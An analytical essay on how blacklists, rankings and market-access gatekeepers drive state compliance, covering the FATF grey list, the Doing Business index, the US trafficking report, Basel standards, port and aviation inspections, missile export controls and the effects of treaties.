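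Case-Ruchala and Nance argue that participants at every level of the FATF's system follow procedures without checking the results. The FATF prepares its lists carefully but does not track how they affect a country's economy. Governments pass the laws it calls for because they believe a listing would be ruinous, but they don't make sure that banks apply them. Banks adopt the recommended routines without finding out whether they stop dirty money. Case-Ruchala and Nance call much of this compliance ceremonial. They compare the FATF with the oil exporters' group OPEC, citing research that OPEC can't set the world price even though other governments treat it as a powerful cartel.

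There is plenty of evidence that governments fear being listed. One official told Sharman that the prospect of a blacklisting concentrated minds like "a gun to the head". In 2019 Pakistan's foreign minister, Shah Mahmood Qureshi, said that staying on the grey list could cost his country $10 billion a year, far more than the better estimates would suggest. *Economic impact of FATF Greylisting* (2024) points out that such claims also help people who want reform push governments to comply. In the simple model set out earlier, an exaggerated expectation of loss deters as well as an accurate one, at least until someone checks the estimate.

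Morse thinks the losses are real and drive reform, and she offers the Philippines as an example. Foreign banks' lending there changed little when the FATF first grey-listed the country, but fell sharply after the FATF threatened to move it to a harsher list. Companies that handle the wages Filipinos send home from abroad then lobbied for new laws. Among all listed countries, those where cross-border banking mattered most complied fastest.

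That last finding fits both explanations, because a country that depends on foreign banks has more to lose and more to fear. The Philippine figures cover only one country and don't show how lending would have changed without the threat. *Economic impact of FATF Greylisting* found that listings were associated with worse results on several economic and financial measures, particularly between 2008 and 2015. It also found some improvements after 2015, such as higher stock market values and fewer bad loans. From February 2016 the FATF added only countries that had committed to an action plan, which may have made a listing less alarming to investors.

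Governments' behaviour may never settle the argument, since a modest loss from listing and an exaggerated fear of it would produce the same laws. But an unfounded fear should fade as governments watch their neighbours go through a listing unharmed, and 16 years after the present system began, countries still work hard to get off the list. That supports the view that listing causes a real loss, though Meyer and Rowan would reply that myths last because nobody checks them. Whether compliance is ceremonial is easier to test, by looking at what a listed government does after it passes the laws.

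### Pakistan's second listing

Pakistan was on the grey list from 2012 to 2015 and left after improving its laws, but the changes had little visible effect in practice. The FATF listed it again in June 2018. In 2019, the Asia/Pacific Group on Money Laundering, the FATF's regional partner, published an evaluation that rated Pakistan's effectiveness low on ten of the 11 outcomes and moderate on the other. It found Pakistan fully or largely compliant with only ten of the 40 Recommendations.

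The new action plan had 27 items and dealt almost entirely with terrorist financing. Several items required results. Pakistan had to act against illegal money transfer businesses and people who smuggled cash across its borders. It also had to deny money, property and services to groups under UN sanctions, and show that its courts were punishing those who financed them. The original deadline was September 2019.

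Pakistan's parliament passed more than a dozen of the laws in 2020. One made it easier to help foreign prosecutors, and another regulated religious endowments in Islamabad. The opposition-controlled Senate rejected some of the bills, so the government called a joint sitting in September to pass them. By 2022 Pakistan was fully or largely compliant with 38 of the 40 Recommendations.

Prosecutions changed too. The best-known case is that of Hafiz Saeed, who founded Lashkar-e-Taiba, the group that India and the United States blame for the 2008 Mumbai attacks. The UN put him under sanctions that year, and for the next decade Pakistani authorities repeatedly detained and released him. In July 2019 they arrested him on charges of financing terrorism. In February 2020, days before an FATF meeting, a court in Lahore sentenced him to five and a half years in prison, and he later received longer sentences.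 Zaki-ur-Rehman Lakhvi, another of the group's leaders, went to prison for the same offence in 2021.

By June 2021 Pakistan had completed 26 of the 27 items in its FATF action plan. The FATF kept it on the list because the last item required Pakistan to show that it was investigating and prosecuting senior leaders of groups under UN sanctions. The FATF also gave Pakistan a second plan, with seven items on money laundering. A year later news emerged that a Pakistani court had sentenced Sajid Mir, whom the United States accuses of directing the Mumbai attacks, to 15 years for terrorist financing. Pakistani officials had earlier claimed that he was dead. The FATF visited Pakistan and then removed it from the list in October 2022.

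Pakistan's prosecutions were a real change in conduct. Men whom the state had protected or tolerated for years went to prison, and the timing of the cases closely follows the FATF's calendar. But India and the United States also wanted these men punished, and the International Monetary Fund, which agreed to lend Pakistan $6 billion in 2019, made progress on the action plan part of its programme. The convictions of a few famous defendants are weak evidence of how ordinary banks and prosecutors behave, and Pakistan could release the men once the FATF stops monitoring it.

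The contrast with Pakistan's first listing suggests that the content of an action plan matters a lot. Pakistan mostly passed laws when that was enough to get off the list, but it produced convictions when the FATF insisted on them. South Africa, listed in 2023, followed a similar path. It had passed two large packages of legislation even before the listing, but the last two of its 22 action items were about investigating and prosecuting complex money laundering and terrorist financing, and it left the list only in October 2025. Iraq may face the same test. According to Insight Threat Intel's *Terrorist Financing Developments You Shouldn't Miss from FATF*, its 2026 listing is also its second, and the FATF wants it to show more effective investigations and prosecutions.

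### Charities, customers and poor countries

Governments can also comply in ways that do harm. The FATF asks them to identify which charities terrorists might exploit and to supervise those. In its 2022 study, 59 per cent of the FATF members it sampled and 81 per cent of the other countries did not supervise charities according to risk. A government that hasn't worked out which charities are at risk may ignore the problem or put the same burden on every charity.

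A government may also use the standards against its critics. In December 2020 Turkey passed a law, which it presented as a response to the FATF, that let the interior minister suspend charity officers facing terrorism charges. Amnesty International warned that the government could use the law to silence human rights groups, because Turkish prosecutors bring such charges freely. The FATF still grey-listed Turkey in October 2021. The FATF's *Comprehensive Update on Terrorist Financing Risks* (2025) calls on governments to ensure that their measures do not impede impartial humanitarian work, and warns that rules based on assumed risks may violate human rights.

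Bank customers can suffer even when they have done nothing wrong. Morse describes Caribbean countries that once had four or five international banks and now have a single regional one, which can charge more because it has no competitors. For a time, no foreign bank would do business in Vanuatu or Nauru. Morse blames the FATF only in part, because banks were also adjusting to stricter capital rules after the financial crisis. *International Institutions and Spillover Effects* (Morse 2020) links new banking rules from those years to a fall in exports. The FATF has told banks to judge customers individually instead of dropping whole countries, but it can't order them to keep an account open.

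Any system that relies on private companies to impose the penalty can hurt people who have no influence over their country's laws. A bank that wants to reduce its risk will often drop its poorest customers first, because they are usually the least profitable.

For small, poor states, meeting the standards may be a bad use of scarce officials' time. Morse gives the example of Fiji, which might reasonably ask why it needs elaborate laws if it has little financial crime. A finance ministry with a handful of qualified lawyers can spend months preparing for evaluators, which takes those lawyers away from work on tax collection or bank failures. Case-Ruchala and Nance cite research by Azinge-Egbiri on African governments that present themselves as compliant while doing little about illicit money. Copying a law without enforcing it may be a sensible response from a government that can't afford real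 enforcement.

### Why the FATF doesn't list the strongest countries

Among the FATF's own members, Greece, Argentina, Turkey and South Africa have all been on the grey list, but no G7 member has. Insight Threat Intel's *Greylisted and Red Flags* counted 87 countries that had been listed. Of the places on the grey list when it was published in 2025, it classed only Bulgaria, Monaco and the British Virgin Islands as part of the Global North. Bulgaria and Monaco have since left the list.

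Some of this difference is deserved, since FATF members score better on enforcement in the FATF's own ratings. But the criteria for review also matter, because a country is sent to the review group for having many weaknesses, regardless of how serious any one of them is. In 2016 evaluators found the United States non-compliant on the transparency of company ownership, because most American states let people register a company without saying who owned it. They rated its effectiveness in this area low, the worst of four grades. Yet the United States was rated low or moderate on only three of the 11 outcomes, and the threshold for review is nine.

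The ratings also take little account of how much money is involved. Morse observes that if only 1 per cent of the money passing through the American financial system came from crime, the total would still be enormous. A small country with much worse laws can do far less damage. The American gap was therefore among the most important in the world, but the listing criteria gave the FATF no reason to act on it.

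Congress eventually responded with the Corporate Transparency Act of 2021, which required most small companies to report their real owners to the Treasury. In 2024 the FATF raised the American rating on this Recommendation to largely compliant. But in March 2025 the Treasury exempted every company formed in the United States, leaving only foreign companies registered to do business there. The Treasury estimated that this cut the number of companies that had to report from about 32 million to about 12,000. Under the rules for the new round of evaluations, a change in the law reopens a country's technical rating, so the FATF can downgrade the United States again, though one more bad rating would still leave it far from the grey list.

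The FATF's pressure works because most listed countries need foreign banks more than those banks need them. A bank in Frankfurt, for example, can manage without customers in Laos. But foreign banks can't do without dollars, so they need the United States more than it needs them and would probably not punish it if the FATF listed it.

Politics also affects cases that the criteria don't settle. The Geneva Centre for Security Policy's *The Fight Against Money Laundering and Terrorist Financing* argues that member states' interests are politicising the listing process. India's foreign minister, Subrahmanyam Jaishankar, gave critics some support in 2021 when he told members of his party that Pakistan was on the grey list because of India's efforts, though Pakistan's ratings were bad enough to justify the listing without those efforts. Zerden points to Afghanistan, where the Taliban's return in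 2021 put people under international terrorism sanctions in charge of the central bank. The FATF responded with a mild statement.

The FATF's strongest action against a powerful member has been against Russia. In 2022, after the invasion of Ukraine, it barred Russia from leadership and advisory roles, and in February 2023 it suspended Russia's membership. Ukraine has repeatedly urged the FATF to blacklist Russia as well. That would need consensus among the members, who include China and India, and both have kept close economic ties with Russia. Russia had also received fairly good marks in its 2019 evaluation, so its ratings gave the FATF no grounds for listing it. The suspension keeps Russian officials out of the FATF's meetings but doesn't require banks to check Russian customers more closely. Banks that avoid Russia do so mainly because of American and European sanctions, which are binding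 law.

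## How do other regimes use rankings and market access?

The FATF's grey list can damage a country's reputation and lose it business, so it is hard to tell which threat leads governments to comply. Other regimes rely mostly on one or the other. Many governments have changed laws and paperwork in response to rankings that carry almost no material penalty. Costlier changes, such as repairing ships or hiring safety inspectors, have more often come after a gatekeeper closed a market, mainly where the offender wanted access to that market and the gatekeeper could bear the consequences of closing it.

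| Regime | Rule | Assessor | Gatekeeper | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doing Business | No agreed rule; the index rewarded cheap and quick business regulation | World Bank | None, though investors could take notice | A low rank |
| Trafficking in Persons report | Minimum standards in an American statute | US State Department | US government, for aid only | A low tier, sometimes lost aid |
| Basel standards | Non-binding rules on bank capital | Officials from other member countries | None | A poor published grade |
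| Paris Memorandum | Binding shipping conventions, enforced through a non-binding agreement | Port inspectors | Port authorities | Detention, then a ban |
| Aviation safety ratings | Binding standards under the Chicago Convention | US and EU regulators | The same regulators | No new routes, or a ban |
| Missile Technology Control Regime | Non-binding export guidelines | Each member government | Export-licensing offices | Refusal of technology |

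### The World Bank's Doing Business ranking

Political scientists call published ratings of countries "global performance indicators". *Politics by Number*, by Kelley and Simmons, cites a 2008 count of 178 such indicators and describes three ways they can work. Voters and campaigners may use a bad rating against their government, the officials responsible may be embarrassed in front of their peers, and investors or foreign governments may react to it.

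The World Bank's Doing Business was among the best-known rankings. From 2002 the Bank published data such as how long it took to start a company, and in 2006 it began to rank every country it covered. No treaty required governments to deregulate, and the Bank imposed no penalty for a low rank, though some American development aid depended partly on the scores.

Governments tried hard to climb the World Bank's Ease of Doing Business index. In *The Power of Ranking*, Doshi, Kelley and Simmons (2019) looked at English-language news stories from 2016 in which senior officials from 26 countries discussed the index, and found that half of these countries had publicly committed to a target rank. Vladimir Putin wanted Russia to rise from 120th in 2011 to 20th in 2018. More than 50 governments had reform committees that used the index. From 2007 to 2014, those countries made 2.7 reforms a year, compared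 with 1.2 elsewhere, and rose 11 places while the others fell 13.

Countries with committees may have been keener on reform. But they gained about 1.03 places for each reform, compared with 0.55 for other countries, which suggests that they picked the reforms the index counted.

Doshi and her co-authors also tested whether governments reformed faster once the Bank published ranks. After allowing for the existing trend, they found that the cost of starting a company fell by roughly a further 5 per cent after 2006 and the number of procedures by 2 per cent. Both results are only just significant at the 10 per cent level, and waiting times and minimum capital showed no clear change. The Bank had already released data and partial lists before 2006, which made any effect of the ranks harder to detect.

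Their experiment with investors gives cleaner evidence. They asked 150 American investment professionals to rate, from 1 to 7, how likely they were to recommend investing in an unnamed emerging economy. Everyone saw the same figures for growth, inflation, unemployment and income. One group also read that the country ranked 30th in Doing Business, another that it ranked 130th, and a third saw no rank. The first group scored the country 1.13 points higher than the second.

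Compared with no rank, a good rank made almost no difference (0.15 points, not significant), while a bad rank lowered the score by about a point. The effect of a bad rank shrinks to 0.59 points, significant only at the 10 per cent level, after controls for the investors' backgrounds. Real investors also have far more information about a country than five numbers. Still, the asymmetry supports governments' belief that a bad listing can hurt them.

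It is much less clear that companies found business easier. Doshi and colleagues cite a study that compared the index with surveys of firms and found that formal rules were a poor predictor of practice. Some firms in countries ranked low for construction permits got them faster than firms in countries ranked high.

The World Bank ended its Doing Business ranking because its own staff had altered the data. In *Investigation of Data Irregularities in Doing Business 2018 and Doing Business 2020*, Machen, Jones and colleagues (2021), lawyers hired by the Bank, traced what happened to China's ranking. China had ranked 78th in the 2017 edition, and its officials had complained repeatedly that this ignored their reforms. The final draft of the 2018 edition put China 85th because similar countries had improved more. At the time, the Bank was negotiating for more capital from its member governments,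 including China.

Aides to the Bank's president, Jim Yong Kim, asked staff to recalculate China's rank with Hong Kong's data included. The chief executive, Kristalina Georgieva, rejected that idea for political reasons and asked for another solution. Staff then changed three data points, which raised China's score by almost one point and its rank by seven places, back to 78th. For the 2020 edition, staff raised Saudi Arabia's score to move the country past Jordan on a list of the most improved countries. Saudi Arabia was paying the Bank for advice at the time.

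Georgieva, by then head of the IMF, said she disagreed "fundamentally" with the findings about her, the Press Herald reported. The World Bank (2021) closed Doing Business that September, saying that trust in its research was vital. Governments wanted a high rank enough to press for one, and the Bank needed things from the governments it was ranking. The FATF's members also judge one another, but its consensus rule makes a quiet change like this harder.

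The World Bank's replacement report, Business Ready, plays down comparison. A Bank official told Reuters, in an article carried by ThePrint, that the report does not even use the word "rank". But it does publish scores, which anyone can put in order. *Business Ready 2025* covered 101 economies. *Philippines ranks 53rd in World Bank's 2025 business readiness report* (The Manila Times, 2026) reports that the head of the Philippine anti-red-tape agency welcomed his country's 53rd place.

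### The US trafficking report

Since 2001 the US State Department has graded other governments' efforts against human trafficking from Tier 1 (best) to Tier 3 (worst). In 2004 it added a watch list between Tiers 2 and 3. Most countries are parties to a binding UN protocol of 2000 that requires them to make trafficking a crime, so the American grades add pressure to meet an existing treaty duty.

Kelley and Simmons studied which countries outlawed all forms of trafficking between 2000 and 2011. In any given year, a country in the report was 3.6 to 3.9 times as likely to do so as one that the report left out. Worse grades went with faster action, except at the top:

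| Grade | Likelihood of passing a law, compared with unrated countries |
|---|---|
| Tier 1 | 2.6 to 3.4 times |
| Tier 2 | 1.7 to 1.9 times |
| Watch list | 4.6 to 4.9 times |
| Tier 3 | 7.2 to 8.2 times |

A country's first fall to the watch list or below doubled its likelihood of passing a law by the third year. Kelley and Simmons suggest that Tier 1 countries acted to protect a good grade, though these governments might have legislated anyway.

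The State Department did not choose countries at random, and it might have graded those that were already about to pass a law. Kelley and Simmons found little sign of this. Countries mostly entered the report when they had a serious trafficking problem and there was enough information about them. Those with the worst grades tended to be more corrupt and less democratic, which should have made a new law less likely. The results also held when EU members, which had to pass such laws under EU rules, were excluded.

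In the same models, countries that had ratified the UN protocol were only 1.8 to 1.9 times as likely to pass a law as countries that had not. The comparison suggests that ratification alone did not push many governments to legislate quickly. It does not establish that a grade has twice the effect of a treaty, because governments choose whether to ratify and the study used the State Department's own definition of a proper law.

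A government with a low grade can lose American aid. The U.S. Code's *Actions against governments failing to meet minimum standards* makes it American policy to withhold aid that is neither humanitarian nor related to trade from governments that fall short of the standards and are making no significant effort to meet them. The Trump administration's *Presidential Determination With Respect to the Efforts of Foreign Governments* (2025) withheld such aid from Afghanistan, Chad, Iran, South Sudan and Venezuela. But presidents have waived most such penalties, and some targets, such as Iran, had practically no aid to lose. Kelley and Simmons found that countries responded to the report even if they received no American aid, while aid without a grade had little effect. Most of the report's effect therefore seems to have come from reputation.

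The study measured laws, not enforcement. *Cabo Verde Moves Up to Tier 2 on Trafficking* (The Rio Times, 2026) reports that Cabo Verde left the watch list in October 2026 after a year with one new prosecution and no convictions. Some governments don't respond to the pressure at all. According to *N. Korea slams US human trafficking report as grave provocation* (The Korea Times, 2026), North Korea was in Tier 3 for the 24th year in a row and called the report a "provocation". Guzman's model predicts this lack of response from a government that nobody trusts.

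The office that writes the report has also become weaker. It lost 71 per cent of its staff in 2025, and that year's edition came out almost three months late, BusinessDay reported. The next edition appeared in October 2026, although the legal deadline is 30 June. The United States also grades itself, and ATEST (2025), a coalition of American anti-trafficking groups, called it "an open question" whether the country would still deserve Tier 1 the following year.

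### Basel's grades for bank regulation

The Basel Committee, whose members are central banks and bank supervisors from 28 jurisdictions, sets standards for how much capital a bank needs. Capital is mostly shareholders' money and retained profit, and it absorbs losses before depositors lose money. The Committee's decisions have no legal force, so each jurisdiction has to write them into its own law.

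Since 2012, teams of officials from other members have compared those laws with the standards and published one of four grades, from "compliant" to "non-compliant". Several governments, including China's and Switzerland's, amended their rules during their assessments. Every member has adopted the core of Basel III, the package that followed the 2008 financial crisis.

The largest members have complied less readily when a rule hurt their banks. In 2014 assessors graded the European Union "materially non-compliant", the second-worst grade, partly because it exempted many derivatives contracts from a capital charge. No foreign regulator shut out European banks, and the EU kept the exemption.

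The last part of Basel III, agreed in 2017, limits how far a bank can use its own risk models to reduce its capital. If the standard method puts a bank's risk-weighted assets at $100 billion and the bank's own model puts them at $60 billion, the bank must count at least $72.5 billion. The Basel Committee moved the deadline from 2022 to 2023 because of the pandemic. The EU applied most of the package in 2025 but postponed the rules on trading risk to 2027. Britain also postponed its version to 2027, in part to see what the United States would do. American regulators proposed rules in 2023 that would have raised big banks' capital requirements by about 16 per cent, then promised a much milder version after the banks protested, but neither version took effect.

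These delays were public, since anyone could read the deadlines and the grades. Each large jurisdiction feared that its banks would lose business to less strictly regulated rivals, so when one delayed, the others had a reason to wait. A bad grade could not outweigh that fear, because nobody was prepared to close New York, London or Frankfurt to a major partner's banks.

### Port inspections under the Paris Memorandum

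International conventions require states to ensure that ships under their flags are safe, limit pollution and treat crews decently. But shipowners can choose their flag, and some flag states collect registration fees and inspect very little. Under the Paris Memorandum, which took effect in 1982, maritime authorities in Europe and Canada agree to help enforce these standards by inspecting foreign ships that call at their ports.

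Inspectors choose ships by risk, examining a high-risk ship about every six months and a low-risk one every two to three years. The risk profile depends on the ship's age and type and on the records of its owner and flag. The members publish the flags' records in white, grey and black lists. Inspectors first check the ship's certificates and general condition, and look further if something seems wrong. If a fault makes the ship dangerous, the port detains it until the owner repairs the fault. If a ship with a grey-listed or blacklisted flag is detained too many times, the members ban it from all their ports, for at least three months the first time and twelve the second.

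The Memorandum is not legally binding, but the conventions that supply its standards are, and so are the EU directives that oblige member states to carry out the inspections. Ports also give no better treatment to ships whose flag state never ratified a convention, so an owner can't escape the rules by registering in a country that rejects them.

Inspectors detained ships in nearly one in ten inspections in 2000 and in about one in 25 in recent years. Better targeting should have pushed the rate up, so the fall probably reflects safer ships, though owners may also have sent their worst vessels elsewhere. Pierre Cariou, Maximo Mejia and François-Charles Wolff measured conduct much more directly than any of the rankings does. They followed individual ships in Swedish records from 1996 to 2001 and found that inspectors reported about 60 per cent fewer faults at the next inspection.

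### Aviation safety ratings

The Chicago Convention of 1944 requires governments to license pilots, certify aircraft and supervise airlines according to common standards. For decades a government that neglected these duties faced little penalty. In 1992 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) began to assess whether aviation authorities met the standards in countries whose airlines flew, or wanted to fly, to the United States.

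The FAA assesses a country's aviation regulator, not its airlines. FAA officials visit the country and examine its aviation law, inspector training and licensing records. If the country fails, it drops to Category 2. Its airlines may continue their existing flights to the United States under closer supervision, but can't add routes or carry passengers on tickets sold under an American partner's flight code.

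India lost its top rating in January 2014, a few days after its cabinet approved 75 more safety inspectors to try to avoid the downgrade. It regained the rating in April 2015. Mexico was in Category 2 for 28 months from May 2021. During that time, American airlines could add flights to Mexican resorts, but their Mexican rivals could not. Mexico amended its aviation law before it regained its rating. Thailand took more than nine years to regain its rating, from December 2015 to April 2025. Its national carrier had stopped flying to the United States shortly before the downgrade, so it had much less to lose.

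Three cases can't prove that lost routes caused the reforms, and the FAA doesn't publish enough detail for outsiders to check its ratings. But India and Mexico had been bound by the same standards for decades, and corrected these faults when their airlines' growth depended on it.

The European Union's system, which began in 2006, is harsher. The European Commission can ban one airline or every airline that a country supervises, and the ban can cover flights they already operate. Experts from the member states advise the Commission, and a banned airline has a right to be heard.

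### The Missile Technology Control Regime

The G7 countries set up the Missile Technology Control Regime in 1987 as a group of supplier countries, and it now has 35 members. Its guidelines set a strong presumption against exporting any rocket or drone that can carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometres, and rule out exporting the factories that make them. Members decide case by case whether to export parts and materials that also have civilian uses.

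The Missile Technology Control Regime has no treaty, inspectors or penalty for members that ignore its guidelines. National export laws give the guidelines force, because a company that ships a controlled part without a licence commits a crime in its home country. Most of the pressure falls on buyers, including governments that never accepted the guidelines. American law also imposes sanctions on foreign companies that trade in forbidden missile technology.

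Refusals to supply have slowed some missile and rocket programmes. Argentina's Condor II missile relied on European companies for parts and expertise. Argentina abandoned it in the early 1990s, under American pressure and short of money, and joined the Missile Technology Control Regime in 1993. Russia's space agency had agreed to sell India cryogenic rocket engines and the technology to build them. The United States imposed sanctions on both countries' space agencies in 1992. The next year Russia agreed to supply the engines without the technology, and the United States opened the way for Russia to launch commercial satellites and join its space station project. India did not successfully fly its own cryogenic engine until 2014.

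The club had much less effect on suppliers outside it. North Korea sold missiles to Iran, Pakistan and Syria. China sold missile parts to Pakistan in the early 1990s and later sold armed drones to Gulf states that the United States had refused to supply. After failing to persuade the other members to treat slower drones more leniently, the United States announced in 2020 that it would do so on its own, much as it had with its nuclear deal with India. Governments keep most licence refusals confidential, so nobody can reliably count the sales that the guidelines prevented.

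### What trade law allows

Members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) generally may not ban one another's goods or favour one member over another, but there are exceptions for purposes such as protecting health, natural resources and national security. In 1998 the WTO's Appellate Body ruled against an American ban on shrimp from countries that did not make fishing boats protect sea turtles. It accepted the aim but objected that the United States had insisted on its own method and had negotiated seriously with only some of the countries. The ban survived a second challenge in 2001, after the United States had agreed to accept equally effective methods. A gatekeeper's restrictions are therefore more likely to survive a challenge if it applies one test to everybody and listens to those it excludes. Using an international standard also helps, because a technical regulation that is based on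 one and serves a purpose such as safety is presumed under WTO rules not to be an unnecessary obstacle to trade.

The WTO's separate rules for services let governments protect the stability of their banks, and they exclude airline routes almost entirely. Panama challenged the taxes and restrictions that Argentina imposed on countries it listed as refusing to share tax information. Panama lost on appeal in 2016 because the first panel had not properly shown that services from listed and unlisted countries were alike. The security exception is more disputed. A WTO panel held in 2019 that it could review a government's use of that exception, but the United States denies that panels have this power. Since December 2019 the Appellate Body has had too few judges to hear cases, so a government that loses can often block the result by appealing.

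### Five conditions and the cases that don't fit

*Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing* makes a credible assessor a condition for success, and the six regimes suggest four more: a breach that outsiders can see, few alternative markets, a light burden on the gatekeeper, and a clear way to regain access. None of these five conditions is strictly necessary. The offender's need for the market and the burden on the gatekeeper explain the most about whether a regime succeeds.

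Several failures occur because the companies involved can do business elsewhere. Since 2022 hundreds of old tankers, many with doubtful flags or insurance, have carried Russian oil to India and China. They pass close to European coasts but don't call at European ports, so inspectors under the Paris Memorandum cannot detain them. Almost all airlines from the Democratic Republic of the Congo have been under the EU's ban since 2006, but few could have expected much business in Europe anyway.

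Current trade can understate how much a country has to lose from a ban. When the EU banned all Indonesian airlines in 2007, the national carrier, Garuda, had already given up its European route. Indonesia still improved its supervision. The EU lifted its ban on Garuda in 2009, and the airline resumed flights to Amsterdam the next year. The government wanted future access to the European market, and the ban also embarrassed it in front of tourists and its own passengers, especially after a series of crashes.

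A gatekeeper can credibly threaten to close its market if it would lose little by doing so. A port loses little when it detains one ship, and because neighbouring ports apply the same rules, the owner can't easily take the cargo to one of them. Basel's members, however, would harm their own financial centres by excluding one another's banks, and American drone makers lost sales to China. A gatekeeper will still accept a large loss if it cares enough about the result, as in Thompson's model. To stop Russia's technology sale to India, for example, the United States gave Russia access to its launch market and a share in a prestigious project. Such cases are therefore rare and depend on one government's priorities.

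An assessor needs an audience that the target cares about, and a powerful country can command one without being impartial, at least for a while. Chuang and Gallagher, in *The Use of Indicators to Measure Government Responses to Human Trafficking*, stress that one government unilaterally sets the trafficking report's criteria and assigns its grades. Kelley and Simmons call the grading "hardly scientific", yet dozens of countries changed their laws. The World Bank's Doing Business ranking also kept its influence for years after researchers had shown how poorly it matched practice, though the Bank closed it when it lost the public's trust.

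It also helps if outsiders can see the breach. An inspector can find a broken lifeboat in minutes, and anyone can look up whether a country has a trafficking law. But visibility is not always enough. The EU's departure from Basel was public and officially graded, yet nothing happened. In aviation, passengers cannot see whether a foreign ministry trains its inspectors properly, but the FAA finds out by making access to the American market depend on letting its assessors in. A regulator that controls access to a valuable market can therefore uncover breaches that outsiders would not see.

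Offenders have more reason to reform if they know what will restore their access. Port authorities give the shipowner a list of repairs, and the FAA reassesses a country that has corrected its faults. But Doing Business had the clearest criteria of all, and governments used them to find the changes that would raise their rank most for the least effort. Cabo Verde's promotion after a single prosecution raises a similar doubt about whether clear criteria produce real reform. They work best when they require changes that are hard to fake, such as a repaired hull or the convictions that the FATF demanded from Pakistan.

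## What does a binding treaty add?

India and Mexico fell short of their treaty duty to supervise airlines until access to the American market depended on meeting it, so the legal obligation seems to have done little by itself. Most research on treaties also suggests that a legal promise alone does little, although one long dispute among researchers has ended with the conclusion that it has a modest effect. Treaties do more when they supply something governments can't easily arrange without one, such as regular inspections of military sites or permission to restrict trade.

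### What binding form can supply

States usually sign a treaty first and ratify it later, and ratification is the step that binds them. In many countries it needs the legislature's approval, so a government has to persuade its opponents or outvote them. Ratification can also change domestic law. Dutch courts can apply some treaty provisions directly, even against a Dutch statute, while British courts need an act of Parliament first. Some treaties require parties to pass laws, as the Chemical Weapons Convention does by making every party criminalize the development and use of chemical weapons. This is only a limited advantage over soft law, because the FATF's non-binding recommendations also lead governments to pass criminal laws.

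A treaty can let a court settle disputes, though usually only between states that have accepted the court's authority. In 2004 the International Court of Justice found that the United States had failed to tell 51 Mexicans on death row of their right to contact their consulate, and it ordered a review of their cases. In 2008 the US Supreme Court held that American courts did not have to follow that ruling without an act of Congress. Texas executed one of the men, José Medellín, that August.

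Treaties can also help a government defend itself against a legal challenge. The tobacco company Philip Morris challenged Uruguay's rules on cigarette packets before an arbitration tribunal and lost. According to *The WHO FCTC’s lessons for addressing the commercial determinants of health*, the World Health Organization's tobacco treaty was central to Uruguay's defence.

A country can invite inspectors without a treaty, as India did when it let the FAA assess its aviation regulator. A treaty can give inspectors a standing right to come, so that refusing them is itself a breach. *Strategies for achieving global collective action on antimicrobial resistance* explains that disarmament depends on this right more than trade does. Reciprocity can protect a trade bargain, but one state's secret weapons threaten all the others, so all have an interest in independent checks. Even a treaty right may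 have gaps. The American law that implements the Chemical Weapons Convention, for example, lets the president refuse an inspection that may threaten national security.

Whether an agreement is binding also affects retaliation. In international law, a countermeasure is an act that would normally be illegal but is lawful as a response to another state's breach. (The FATF uses the word more loosely.) In February 2023 Russia suspended its participation in New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons. The United States then stopped sending Russia the required updates on its missiles and launchers, and called this a lawful countermeasure. States need this justification only when retaliating would otherwise breach an obligation to the offender. A German bank, for example, has no duty to provide Laos with an account, so it needs no legal justification to close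 one.

A treaty binds the state, so a new government inherits it and has to comply, break it or formally withdraw. This partly answers Brewster's point that governments look no further than the end of their term. But in *When Preferences and Commitments Collide* (2009), Joseph Grieco, Christopher Gelpi and Camber Warren found that a country's compliance with an IMF rule that countries accept permanently depended partly on whether its government had moved to the left or right since accepting it.

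### What a treaty costs

Governments began negotiating a treaty on plastic pollution in 2022. Utrecht University's *Global environmental treaties are paralysed* reports that the talks collapsed for the second time in August 2025, after 12 days in Geneva without progress on the text. When negotiators work by consensus, the least willing governments can also hold out for weak terms, so a treaty that takes years to negotiate may still require very little.

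Any government can stay out of a treaty. The United States never ratified the Convention on Biological Diversity, and *The latent net effectiveness of institutional complexes* puts the Convention members' share of world GDP at about 71 per cent. A government that has joined a treaty can usually leave after giving notice, often three months to a year, which lets it escape an obligation without breaking it.

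Negotiators often have to trade strict terms for wide participation. Strict inspections and penalties give reluctant governments a reason to stay out, while a weak text may attract nearly every government but change very little.

### The average treaty

*Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, by Poirier and Hoffman, summarises a synthesis of 224 quantitative studies that they and their colleagues published in 2022. The synthesis found that only trade and finance treaties consistently produced the results governments intended. Treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues and security had no measurable effect overall. The UN Convention on the Rights of the Child was associated with more child labour, perhaps because repressive governments join for the diplomatic credit and expect no punishment for ignoring the convention.

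The researchers compared treaties outside trade and finance with and without four features: complaint procedures, oversight, transparency and enforcement. Only enforcement, such as financial sanctions or expulsion, was associated with better results. That fits the evidence from ports and airlines, but it fits less well with the American trafficking report, which seems to have led many governments to pass laws although few faced a real penalty.

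The synthesis is a rough guide, though. To combine studies of subjects as different as torture and pollution, the researchers converted each result into a Z-statistic, which measures how clearly an effect differs from zero, not how large it is. The same small improvement can be clearly distinguishable from zero in a study of 10,000 cases but not in a study of 50. States may also agree to enforcement mainly in treaties they already expect to keep, in which case the penalties deserve less credit for compliance.

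Studies found larger effects when they measured from signature rather than from ratification or entry into force. Poirier and Hoffman suspect that negotiating and signing a treaty influences governments more than the legal duty that follows. Alternatively, governments may sign when they have already decided to change.

### The dispute over Article VIII

Political scientists have argued over this possibility for two decades, using Article VIII of the IMF's founding treaty. A country that accepts the article promises not to restrict payments for current transactions, so importers can get the foreign currency they need to pay their bills. Governments that run short of foreign currency are tempted to break this promise. The IMF offers no direct reward for accepting Article VIII and rarely punishes a breach, so the article is a good test of what a legal promise does without official enforcement.

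*International Law and State Behavior* (Simmons, 2000) argued that a government that accepts the IMF's Article VIII stakes its reputation with investors. The article gives them a clear standard, and regular consultations with the IMF make the country's policy easier to see. By Simmons's estimate, accepting the article made a country up to 27 percentage points less likely to restrict payments. She also found that governments complied more when their neighbours did. Investors can choose between similar countries, and they learn little from one government's breach when the whole region is in breach.

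von Stein (2005), in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, replied that the countries that signed were different to begin with. Her data, which came from Simmons, covered up to 133 IMF members from 1967 to 1997. Signatories restricted payments in 26 per cent of the yearly observations and non-signatories in 76 per cent. But the IMF encourages countries to sign once they have removed most of their restrictions. Among countries that eventually signed, the share with restrictions fell from 70 to 31 per cent about four years before they did so. She compares the problem to testing a drug on people who chose for themselves whether to take it.

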